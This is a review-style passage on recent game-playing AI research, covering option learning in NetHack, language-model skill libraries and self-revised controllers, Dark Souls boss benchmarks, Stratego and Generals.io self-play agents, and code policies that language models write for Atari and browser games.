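In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained agents without recorded games. Their method, SOL, splits the agent into a controller and several *options*, which are policies that each pursue their own reward. In NetHack, the Score option was rewarded for raising the in-game score and the Health option for regaining health. The controller chose which of the two to run and for how long, up to 128 steps, and was rewarded with the game's score.

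The split helps because resting is useful but earns no points. A new character regains about one health point every ten steps, so recovering seven points takes about 70 steps. With γ at 0.99, a kill worth 20 points right after that rest is worth only 20 × 0.99⁷⁰, or about 10, when the rest begins. An agent without options could receive an extra reward for health, but that reward would also penalise damage taken in every fight.

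Henaff and colleagues tested this in a small room full of zombies, with a temple that the zombies could not enter. The agent could not fight them all at once, so it had to retreat and heal. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving.

Earlier methods with options were too slow to train for billions of steps. The implementations tested ran at 55 to 1,200 steps a second in NetHack, while SOL ran at 43,000. SOL uses one network for the controller and all the options, with an extra input that indicates which is active, so a graphics processor can handle many games at once even when they are running different options. A full run of 30 billion steps took about 14 days on one V100 graphics processor and 48 CPUs, or about 336 GPU-hours, which is not far above the upper figure for training GT Sophy.

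SOL achieved clearly higher in-game scores than agents without options, including one that also received the health reward. It also outscored an agent that had options but no separate rewards for them. These results are for the Monk. The pattern was the same for the Ranger and the Archaeologist, although their scores were much lower. Adding the language-model reward from the earlier Motif work raised SOL's score further, and it was still rising when training ended. The researchers compared SOL only with other learned agents, so the experiment does not show whether it plays better than AutoAscend.

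SOL learned an early-game strategy similar to one that experienced players use. At the lowest experience level, the controller chose the Health option 96% of the time. The agent fought monsters that attacked it but did not go looking for them, so it gained some strength on the early levels before exploring further.

The researchers chose the two rewards by hand and also had to change the eat command. In the standard version of the task, an agent can choose to eat but often lacks the key for selecting its food, so they used a modified command that picks an item at random. In two small test worlds, automatically generated option rewards eventually worked about as well as hand-chosen ones, but the researchers did not report a NetHack run with generated rewards.

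### Hand-written skills, chosen by a language model

Cupiał and colleagues went back to hand-written code but left the overall strategy to a language model. Their library, CodeHack, has 78 NetHack routines, called skills, for tasks such as exploring, fighting at close range, picking up armour and escaping in an emergency. The model reads a text description of the game and picks a skill, which then issues individual commands until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

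The experiment tested 14 language models without any training on the game. Every version had the same software for remembering the map and inventory, so the comparison isolates the choice of controls. The default character in the NetHack task is the Monk.

| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Commands and skills | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
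| In-game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills improved play and reduced the compute needed, since the model had to make about a fifth as many decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills but only 3% with single commands.

Single commands were still useful when the skill library lacked something. In one game, GPT-5 could use both skills and single commands when a vault guard demanded that it drop its gold. No skill covered this, so it used single commands to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to the exploration skill. When the researchers removed groups of skills from the library, agents with both kinds of control generally lost less performance than those with only skills.

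Skills also made reinforcement learning more effective. After the same number of updates, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 4.36% progress with skills and 1.94% with single commands. Each batch contained the same number of decisions, but one skill can carry out many commands, so the agent with skills could also see more of the game. Starting from a network that had imitated a larger model's games raised progress to 5.25%.

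### A model that revises its own controller

People wrote the CodeHack skills, but in *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote and revised their own tools while their weights stayed fixed. In each round, a model played ten new games, read the records and revised a collection of Python programs, instructions and notes. The next games began without the earlier conversation, so lessons carried over only through the saved files.

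The character was always a dwarf Valkyrie, a strong fighter. The researchers supplied an expert guide to the game and again measured performance by in-game score. Each game could last up to 50,000 actions or two hours.

| Model | Average score, first 3 rounds | Average score, last 5 of 41 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1,500 | About 1,900 |
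| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 700 | About 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 680 | About 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 570 | About 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 210 | About 120 |

In one early game, Opus 5.5's character died while the model was trying to pray by sending individual keystrokes. The model then added a rule to pray only through the controller program it had written. Nine rounds later, a prayer through that controller healed the character in a game that scored 25,822.

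All six models played the same ten games in each round, so easier games cannot explain why only Opus 5.5 improved so much. But the researchers ran the process only once for each model, so some of the differences may be due to luck. They also did not test a version that spent the same effort on its tools without seeing the game records. Some of Opus 5.5's improvement may therefore have come from having more time to program rather than from learning from its games.

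GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at NetHack, although it had improved the most for its cost across chess, Go and Hex, a board game about connecting two sides. In chess, the researchers gave the models an engine's evaluation of every move in their practice games. No engine evaluated their moves in NetHack, so the models had to work out which decisions had killed their characters.

Opus 5.5 still makes decisions during the game, so the files it wrote are not a standalone bot like AutoAscend. They also differ from the code policies that models have written for real-time games, which have to act without waiting for the model. Opus 5.5's scores don't show whether it plays better or worse than the network that scored over 10,000, because that network played a Monk under different limits.

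### Dark Souls: practice at normal speed

In Dark Souls, the player must get past a series of bosses, powerful enemies that each need different tactics. *DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor et al., 2026) presents software that lets a program fight any of the game's 22 bosses. About four times a second, the program chooses one of 14 actions, such as attacking, healing or rolling left. The software keeps the camera pointed at the boss.

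The researchers wrote a very simple script as a baseline:

```
if health is below 40%: heal, unless it healed very recently
otherwise: alternate between moving forward and attacking
```

It never dodges. They compared it with random play, with the learning algorithms PPO and DQN, and with SCOPE, which evolves a small policy by trying many versions and favouring the best. The results below are for the Asylum Demon, the slow tutorial boss. For the three learners, the results cover every fight during training.

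| Method | What it observed | Practice | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Nothing | None | 0 of 100 |
| Script | Health, read from the game's memory | None | 63 of 100 |
| PPO | A small grey image | 5 runs of 100,000 steps | 5 of 1,971 |
| DQN | A small grey image | 5 runs of 100,000 steps | 8 of 2,469 |
| SCOPE | A compressed grey image | 5 runs of 1,000 fights | 1,065 of 5,000 |

PPO and DQN won at most 0.33% of their fights. They may not have been better than random play, since a player that wins 0.3% of fights has about a 74% chance of losing 100 in a row.

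The script had an advantage because it received exact health values. But SCOPE won 21% of its fights from images alone, and 43% in its best generation, so the images contained enough information to beat this boss. SCOPE did get more practice than PPO and DQN, with 1,000 fights per run compared with an average of about 400 to 500.

Several of the designers' choices probably made learning harder for PPO and DQN. The networks received only one frame at a time, instead of the original DQN's four, so their input did not show whether the boss was raising its hammer or bringing it down.

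The reward also differed little between a good losing attempt and a bad one. It gave 100 for a win and −10 for a death, but removing all of the boss's health earned only 1, and losing all of the player's health subtracted 0.25. Without discounting and the tiny penalty for each step, an agent that died after removing half the boss's health would receive 0.5 − 0.25 − 10 = −9.75, while one that died without landing a blow would receive −10.25. SCOPE used a different measure, on which the same two attempts would score 50 and 0.

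DQN's exploration schedule was also short. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first 10,000 steps, and the network's weights began to change only after those steps, so DQN was taking almost no random actions by the time it started learning.

No method won a fight against the other four bosses in the main test. Against the Capra Demon, who attacks with two dogs in a cramped space, the script removed about 7 of the boss's 771 health points. Agents lasted longer against Chaos Witch Quelaag, typically about a minute, but were no closer to winning, because they did almost no damage before lava or her ranged attacks killed them.

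Part of the difficulty came from the weak starting character that Gezgin and colleagues used for all five bosses, including the last one in the game, which players normally reach after many hours of strengthening their character. When they gave SCOPE a much stronger character, it won 96% of its fights against the Capra Demon. It also beat three other early bosses at least some of the time, but most of the 22 bosses remained unbeaten.

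The agents had little practice by the standards of these algorithms. At four decisions a second, 100,000 steps take about seven hours. The 2013 version of DQN made about 2.5 million decisions in each Atari game, which would take a week of continuous fighting in Dark Souls. Reloading the game after every death adds more time, so even the short runs took between 9 and 41 hours each. The researchers did not test an agent like BBF, which is designed to learn from so little play.

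Gezgin and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how well these methods would perform with more training. They ran five copies of the game on each machine, and found that a computer with 128 GB of memory could run 30. But SOL trained on 30 billion steps of NetHack in two weeks. The same number of steps would take about 240 years in one copy of Dark Souls, or about eight years in 30 copies running at once.

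## Stratego and Generals.io: strong learned play at a small fraction of the cost

Dark Souls runs only at normal speed, but programmers can rewrite a game with short, exact rules so that a computer plays it millions of times faster than people do. Researchers did this for the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io, then trained programs that beat the strongest human players. Training took about 3,070 GPU-hours for Stratego and 670 for Generals.io. Both games hide much of what is on the board, which makes it harder to use the kind of search that chess and Go programs rely on.

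### Why hidden information hinders search

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on their own side of a 10-by-10 board. Each can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

In Stratego, the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done with different pieces, whereas a chess program can give each position a value that depends only on the board and on how well both sides play from there. Suppose a Stratego player has a hidden piece, equally likely to be strong or weak, and can advance it towards an enemy piece. If the opponent retreats, the player gains 1 point. If the opponent attacks, the player gains 2 points with a strong piece and loses 2 with a weak one.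 Holding a weak piece back is worth 0. The player always advances a strong piece, and has to decide how often to bluff by advancing a weak one.

| Weak pieces that advance | Player's average if the opponent always attacks | Opponent's best reply | Value of a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Retreat | 1 |
| One in three | 1 | Attack and retreat are equally good | 0, if the opponent attacks a third of the time |
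| All | 0 | Attack | −2 |

The value of a bluff falls from positive to negative as the player goes from never bluffing to always bluffing, so looking further ahead cannot give it one fixed value. The frequencies in the middle row form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Such an equilibrium usually requires some randomness, because an opponent can exploit a player who always does the same thing.

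The most successful poker programs use search, but their methods need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. A player in Texas hold'em can have any of 1,326 hands, while one side in Stratego can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

### DeepNash: self-play without search

DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not using search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained it by self-play, without human games.

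Self-play can cycle between bluffing more and bluffing less, much as it can cycle between strategies in StarCraft II. The researchers damped these swings by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each action:

η log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability of the action under the current policy and π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference policy. With η at 0.2, an agent that bluffs 40% of the time when the reference bluffs 10% of the time is penalized 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, for each bluff. The opponent's penalty counts as a gain for the agent, so the game remains zero-sum. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In simple games, this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

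DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and came third in the site's rankings. Human knowledge still helped. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team added a filter to remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this test overstated DeepNash's strength because most top players had already left Gravon. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

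### Ataraxos: adding a belief network and search

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learned from self-play. The team released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. One network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. The only reward is the result of the game.

Ataraxos also uses a penalty to keep self-play stable, but its reference policy never changes. That policy picks a movable piece at random and makes a random legal move with it. The penalty's strength at training iteration n is 0.05 / n^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 by iteration 1,000 and ends at about 0.002. The changes to the move network also become smaller during training. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the network improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit. Weakening it too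 slowly left the network weak.

The team then trained a *belief network* to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. In self-play the computer knows what every piece is, so it can provide the right answers for training. During a match, the program searches before each move:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For each legal move, it plays on from those arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides.
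3. After 40 moves it stops and records the network's estimate of the result.
4. It averages the estimates for each legal move.

The program plays out 1,000 of these continuations per move, which takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia for data centres. It does not simply pick the move with the best average, since that would make its play too predictable. It gives each move a new probability proportional to

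(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where q is the move's average value, π is its probability under the move network, and ρ is its probability under the random policy. Suppose the network prefers move A to move B by 60% to 40%, the random policy favours neither, and the search gives A an average of 0.10 and B an average of 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new probabilities are about 27% for A and 73% for B. The search has changed the program's preference, but the opponent still cannot be sure what it will do.

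Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, enough to win about two-thirds of games against the version without it. When the researchers removed π from the formula, the rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the move network alone. The search assumes that the opponent plays like the move network, so without π it exploited the network's habits, which other opponents did not share.

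### The match with Niemeijer, and three other games

Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The researchers paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it in later games. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

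Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to three other games:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego, with eight pieces a side | Won all four 50-game series, against three of the four top-ranked players |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own | Best results so far for two to five players |
| Dou dizhu, a Chinese card game with one player against two | Beat the two leading programs |

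In Barrage, the network played the first three series without search because the belief network was not ready. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. The version with search then beat him by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already played 50 games in which to study its style. In five-player Hanabi, the share of perfect scores rose from 27% to 58% when all five players used search. The dou dizhu program played only against other programs, so that result does not show how it compares with expert players.

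The team kept the general method but trained new networks for each game and changed many of the settings.

### Where the savings came from

Training Ataraxos for Stratego took 16 H100s for a week, plus four for four days to train the belief network:

16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 2,688 + 384 = 3,072 GPU-hours

Sokota and colleagues compared this cost with DeepNash's at 2025 prices. Their estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one of its researchers, who recalled that training took two to three months.

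| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 | 1/500 |
| Games of self-play | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 1/30 |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion | 1/100 |

Learning from less play accounts for more of the saving than spending less on each game or training example. Playing a thirtieth as many games would alone have made training 30 times cheaper, and spending less on each game cut the cost by a further factor of about 17. Measured by training examples, using fewer cut the cost by a factor of about 100, and processing each one more cheaply cut it by a further factor of about 5.

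The remaining factor reflects the faster simulator, newer processors and training on fewer moves per game. Ataraxos trains on at most a quarter of its moves, those that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each training iteration about 2.5 times as fast, and the network learned more from the same number of games.

The fast simulator still made training much more practical. The researchers wrote it to run on graphics processors, aiming for about ten million board updates a second. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves, which would take less than six hours to simulate at that speed and eight months at 10,000 updates a second. With the fast simulator, running and training the networks took up most of the week.

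### Generals.io and its scripted players

Generals.io is a simplified strategy game in the same family as StarCraft II. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and tries to capture the other player's general. Players can see only the cells they own and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Every half-second, both players can move units from one cell to a neighbouring one. When armies meet, the size of the smaller army is subtracted from that of the larger.

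Generals produce a unit every two turns, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains one. A player can also capture neutral castles, which then produce units as fast as a general does. Capturing a castle defended by 45 units uses up 45 of the player's own, and the castle needs 90 turns to replace them. An opponent who attacks during that time may win before the player recovers those units.

Flobot, an early scripted player, has fallen far behind newer programs. A hobbyist known as EklipZ wrote a much stronger script, Human.exe, which tries about thirty plans in a fixed order each turn and uses the first that applies. It plans movements with standard algorithms for finding efficient routes. It also uses hand-written rules to estimate where enemy armies might be after they disappear from view, whereas Ataraxos uses a trained network for this. Human.exe regularly appeared among the top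 players on the public ranking, or ladder, and even expert players found it hard to beat.

### The 2025 agent: human games and a shaped reward

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained the first learned agent to overtake Human.exe. They started with 347,000 recorded games, many of them idle or from old versions of the game. They kept 16,320 that included a strong player and used them for behaviour cloning.

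According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a web account of the project, the cloned network was good enough for roughly the top 150 on the ladder. Self-play then raised it to about the top 100, but it attacked almost constantly, and players who defended well could beat it. To address this, the researchers added a reward for having more land, units and castles than the opponent. The reward is potential-based, so in theory it leaves the best policies unchanged. They also trained the agent against a pool of three earlier versions instead of only the latest one.

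Each stage improved on the one before:

| Comparison | Win rate of the newer version |
|---|---|
| Self-play against cloning alone | 68.8% |
| With the shaped reward, against plain self-play | 71.9% |
| With the pool as well, against the shaped reward alone | 70.2% |

According to the web account, agents trained with different weights on land, units and castles developed visibly different styles. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the best possible policy, and training with limited computation stops well short of that policy.

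After 36 hours of training on one H100, the final agent reached the top 25. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, so the hand-written program, which took years to develop, was still nearly as strong.

### The 2026 agent: nothing but wins and losses

For the next version, Straka and Schmid, now working with Viliam Lisý, removed the human games, the shaped reward and the pool. The new agent began with random play, practised only against its current self, and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training took seven days on four H200s (a later version of the H100), or 672 GPU-hours.

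They entered it on the public ladder for two months in 2026 without further training. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever | 189 | 67 |
| shimatetsu, the other top-rated person | 32 | 18 |
| Human.exe | 13 | 0 |
| The 2025 agent | 22 | 1 |

A connection failure caused the 2025 agent's only loss. The records against the top two players include a few games played after the two months. The researchers recalculated everyone's ratings in six ways, and the agent came first each time. With the formula that gave the most weight to recent games, there was still a 25% chance that another player was rated at least as high. The results against the top two players are therefore stronger evidence of its skill than its place in any one ranking.

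The new agent used about 19 times as many GPU-hours as the 2025 one. Self-play for Generals.io took less compute per game than before, and the researchers used this to run many more games. The extra self-play let them do without the human games and the hand-made reward.

A smaller experiment supports that explanation. The researchers trained eight agents that differed only in their reward. Four were rewarded only for winning or losing, and four also received a shaped reward for land and units. Moving from equal land to a 10% lead added about 0.11, compared with 1 for winning. After 24 hours on one GPU each, the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points. After 48 hours, the lead was about 90, and in two of the four pairs it had disappeared. The researchers expect it to shrink further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long as the final one, so it is unknown whether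 shaping would have made the final agent stronger.

The researchers tested two other techniques that Ataraxos also used. Training on only the most informative quarter of the moves doubled the number of training iterations completed in a day. After 24 hours, the agents that discarded some moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of those that used them all. Unlike in Stratego, discarding moves made little difference to how much the agents learned from the same amount of play. The researchers also kept a running average of the network's weights and used it in matches. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the network with averaged weights was, on average, 65 points stronger than the one with the latest weights.

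These results count against the idea that learning a complex strategy game always requires a large group of training opponents, but they do not show that AlphaStar's league was unnecessary. Generals.io has only one kind of unit, so strategies have fewer ways to counter each other than in StarCraft II.

### What the designers still supplied

The 2026 agent learned its strategy from wins and losses, but its designers processed its observations first, giving it 38 grids of numbers for each position. Some grids acted as a memory, recording the castles it had found, the enemy units it had last seen in each cell, and how long ago it had seen them. It also received the opponent's total land and army over the previous 512 turns. Human players can gather all this by watching, but the network did not have to learn what to remember.

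The network still had to infer where the enemy general was likely to be. On turns after the players had met but before the agent had seen the general, one part of the network concentrated on the right three-by-three block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. The researchers could not tell whether the network used this signal to choose its moves.

Ataraxos received even more help, with 487 grids for each position. Some recorded which pieces had moved away from a threat and which had protected another piece. During training, its designers also declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the real game's 200. The shorter limit produced a stronger program, possibly because it discouraged time-wasting.

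The Generals.io designers also had to arrange the training situations. In a real game the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and a beginner making random moves almost never captures one. Training from scratch on full-size maps therefore failed, because there were no wins or losses to learn from. The designers instead placed the generals only two to six steps apart at first. Whenever the agent could beat a random player in at least 60% of test games, they increased the distance, until it reached 17 to 28 steps. The 2025 agent had avoided this problem by starting from a player that had learned from human games and could already win.

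Finally, the researchers wrote the simulator by hand. The 2025 version ran at 3,500 frames a second on an ordinary 12-core processor, and producing games took longer than training on them. The new version reached 42.8 million frames a second on one H200 when the players moved at random. To check that it followed the real rules, the team replayed 10,000 recorded games and found that every cell matched the official version on every turn.

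### Games that cannot run this fast

The final training settings imply about 40 billion turns of practice. The new simulator could run them in 16 minutes at its top speed. The old one would take more than seven weeks, even at its best speed on a larger server. Playing them at the real game's speed of half a second per turn would take over 600 years.

Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Stratego and Generals.io are unusually suitable because a grid and a few pages of rules describe them completely. A fast copy of Dark Souls would have to reproduce the timing of every attack, the shape of every arena and the behaviour of every boss. Small errors could matter, because an agent might learn to exploit one that the original game doesn't have, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited faulty physics.

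Training on fewer games would help even where each game is slow, but Ataraxos still needed 163 million games. The GT Sophy team, whose simulator ran only in real time, relied on a detailed reward and reused old experience, while Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent trained on fresh games. The shaping experiment suggests that a detailed reward helps most when practice is scarce, because the shaped reward gave its clearest advantage during the first day of training.

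## Breakout and browser games: strategies written by language models

The Stratego and Generals.io agents needed fast simulators because their networks improved gradually over millions of games. A language model can instead write a game-playing program and replace whole parts of it after a few games. In 2026, researchers tested such programs on Atari games and on browser games that keep running while the player chooses a move.

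### Writing, running and revising a program

The method uses a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run commands. The agent writes a policy as ordinary code and runs it in the game. It then reads the score, logs and recorded frames, looks for the cause of the failure, edits the code and tries again. The model's weights never change. During play, the policy runs without the model, whereas a model still directs the NetHack controllers described earlier.

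In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) calls this process "heuristic learning". Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs game environments, and wanted players that needed little enough compute to use in its automatic tests. Weng had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write them using the model GPT-5.4.

At first Weng asked for a strategy that solved Breakout, and the result was mediocre. One cannot tell from a low score whether the program misread the screen, pressed the wrong button or followed a bad plan. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a whole experiment. Codex had to test what each button did, write code to find the ball and paddle, play full games, log every trial, record videos, and simplify the program without lowering the score.

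### Breakout: from 387 to 864 points

The first version read the game's memory. Codex found the ball and paddle on the screen by their colours, then compared their positions with the console's 128 bytes of memory to find which bytes stored those positions.

The program could then calculate where the ball would land. Suppose the ball is at x = 140 and 40 pixels above the paddle, and moves 3 pixels right and 4 down at each step. It will reach the paddle's height in ten steps, at x = 170 if nothing is in the way. If the right wall is at x = 152, the ball bounces back to 2 × 152 − 170 = 134, so the paddle should go there.

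An early version scored 99 points and an adjusted one scored 387. Three further changes took the program to the maximum.

| Score before | What went wrong | New rule | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball repeated a path that hit no bricks | Shift the paddle's target after a long time without points | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim three steps ahead of the ball instead of six | 839 |
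| 839 | Late in the game, the shifted target pulled the paddle away from the ball | Reduce the shift as the ball approaches | 864 |

At 387 points, the paddle was returning the ball reliably, so better aim would not have helped. Codex saw in the video and the log that the ball was repeating the same path. It added a rule that waits for 1,024 steps without a point, then shifts the paddle's target 12 pixels to one side, 12 to the other, and 6 to each side, changing the shift every 256 steps. The ball then hits a different part of the paddle and leaves at a different angle.

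The second change corrected an overreaction. When a low ball was moving sideways at 4 pixels a step, the old rule aimed 24 pixels ahead of it and the new one aimed 12 pixels ahead.

The last change applied to the second of the game's two walls of bricks, each worth 432 points. The target shift now shrinks over the ball's last eight steps, from 12 pixels to 6 when the ball is four steps away, and to zero when it arrives. Codex also added a two-pixel correction for the delay between pressing a button and the paddle moving. The finished program scored 864 in all three test games.

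Codex then replaced the memory-reading code with code that found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colour on the screen. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns that those steps don't include all the play needed to learn Breakout from the screen, because the landing calculation, the target shift and the late-game rule all came from the memory-reading version. DQN, by contrast, had to learn from pixels from the start.

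Montezuma's Revenge was much harder for this method. One run reached 400 points, but its program was essentially a fixed sequence of 86 moves, each lasting several steps. It did not adjust to what was on the screen, so it could not recover if a jump went wrong. Weng thinks such games need programs that can search, remember places and resume a plan after a failure.

### 342 Atari runs against PPO

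Weng also ran the procedure on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, without human hints during the runs. Codex worked on each game three times using the screen and three times using the game's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Weng compared the results with two implementations of PPO, the learning algorithm that OpenAI used for Dota 2. The figures are median human-normalised scores, where 1 is the human reference.

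| Method | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code policies using the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Code policies using memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two implementations | Clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The code policies improved faster at first, but PPO had overtaken them by ten million steps. Results also varied widely between games, which the medians don't show. Code did relatively well in Skiing and Tennis, while PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. Weng gives a higher figure for code, 1.18, but it uses only the best run in each game, chosen after the results were known.

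Comparing Codex and PPO at equal numbers of steps does not equalize their computation, because Weng's count leaves out the work Codex did to read logs, watch videos and write code. PPO also started with random weights, whereas GPT-5.4 had probably been trained on text about many of these games. BBF, a network designed to learn from little play, would be a stronger comparison than PPO. It passed the human reference on average after 100,000 steps per game, although the results cannot be ranked directly because they cover different sets of games and use different types of average.

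Step counts can also leave out steps simulated for planning. Codex also wrote a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and raised its score from about 2,300 to over 6,000. Much of the gain came from testing short sequences of movements in a copy of the physics simulator before each real step. An early version compared 32 six-step sequences, so it simulated 192 steps for every real one. Over a 1,000-step episode, that is 192,000 simulated steps, more than the 106,300 steps logged for the entire experiment.

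### An earlier result with more human help

A year before Weng's post, Kuang, Rong and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise programs for three Atari games, allowing 20 rounds of revision per game (*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, 2025).

| Game | Code policy | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 in 43 minutes | 20 in 10 hours | 19 in 2.4 hours |
| Breakout | 353 in 1.5 hours | 302 in 27 hours | 443 in 3.1 hours |
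| Space Invaders | 1,200 in 36 minutes | 1,383 in 27 hours | 939 in 5.7 hours |

The training times depend heavily on the software. The DQN and PPO runs used eight copies of each game, but Kuang and colleagues note that a faster setup with 32 copies can reach a Breakout score of about 450 in 33 minutes.

The researchers also supplied more of the structure than in Weng's experiments. The programs received lists of objects with their positions and speeds instead of pixels. The researchers divided each policy into functions, such as one to predict the ball's path and another to move the paddle, and described what each should do. For Breakout, they explained which bricks were worth most and why digging a tunnel would help.

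The model still inferred some facts that the instructions left out. In Breakout, it inferred the position of the right wall from the ball's horizontal velocity changing from +6 to −6 at x = 152, and wrote that position into the program.

Scores also depended on the feedback the model received. In Pong, the model could read only 400 steps of play at a time. With rewards from those excerpts alone, its best program scored 7. When the researchers added the result of a full game and a written comment, its best program scored 21, the maximum.

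### Browser games seen only as pixels

The browser games come from *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark with 170 tasks in 34 games. It tested 18 pairings of a model with a control interface. The agents often made partial progress but were far from completing tasks reliably.

One reason is the delay before a model replies. If a model takes three seconds to reply and the game doesn't pause, at least three seconds of actions must already be queued. The reply must contain another three seconds of actions to cover the next delay, so the last of them happens six seconds after the screenshot it was based on.

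In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dealing with this delay. In one, a model with 2 billion parameters plays directly and plans three seconds of actions at a time. The researchers trained it on 395 other browser games, first to imitate Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and then with reinforcement learning on the games' scores.

In the other, Qwen3.8-27B writes a program that receives a new screenshot and chooses an action up to five times a second. The model can submit up to eight versions, each of which plays for at most a minute, and can examine screenshots and error messages between attempts. The model never receives the benchmark's measure of progress. The program can call ready-made vision tools, for example to read text, but no language model chooses its actions.

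A program for 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together, shows how simple such a policy can be. It has 153 lines, and its main rule is roughly:

```
read the 16 tiles from their colours
work out the result of moving up and of moving left
if both are possible: pick the one that merges more tiles,
    or alternate if they are equal
if only one is possible: pick it
if neither is: try down, then right
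```

Each decision took about 5 milliseconds. The program passed its target of 1,024 points in under 26 seconds and finished the minute with 3,192.

On all 170 tasks, the average progress towards the goal was:

| Category | Small model playing directly | Code policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 27.40% | 42.80% |
| Platformer | 22.76% | 28.76% |
| Puzzle | 35.74% | 70.81% |
| Runner | 43.41% | 53.22% |
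| Simulation | 19.81% | 43.51% |
| All tasks | 30.90% | 47.80% |

The code policies completed the task in 27.79% of runs, compared with 12.65% for the small model. On 89 of the tasks, neither method succeeded in any of its four runs.

### Different models and different numbers of attempts

The comparison is between a 27-billion-parameter model that writes programs and a 2-billion-parameter model that plays directly. The difference in size matters less because the larger model was not clearly better at playing directly. On 31 tasks, each from a different game, both models averaged about 21.8% when they planned three seconds at a time. The larger model averaged 26.46% when it planned six seconds at a time.

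The number of attempts matters more. A code run counts the best of up to eight one-minute games, while a direct run is a single three-minute game. Counting the small model's best result in four direct games raises its average from 30.90% to 44.57%, close to the 47.80% for one code run. Those four games take 12 minutes of play, while a code run takes up to eight minutes plus the one-minute recording it starts from. Repeated attempts could therefore explain much of the gap, even without any learning between them.

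Qiu and colleagues also compared the large model's code policies with its best direct setup on the 31 tasks. The code policies averaged 32.30% and the direct setup 26.46%, but the 95% interval for the difference, −1.60 to 13.15 points, included zero. When the model started from one screenshot instead of a recording, its code policies averaged 32.26%, and the interval narrowly excluded zero.

Here too, the best of four direct games scored higher (36.89%) than the average code run. The best of four code runs reached 50.34%. Code probably has an advantage, but the results on these 31 tasks suggest it is much smaller than the 17 points in the main comparison.

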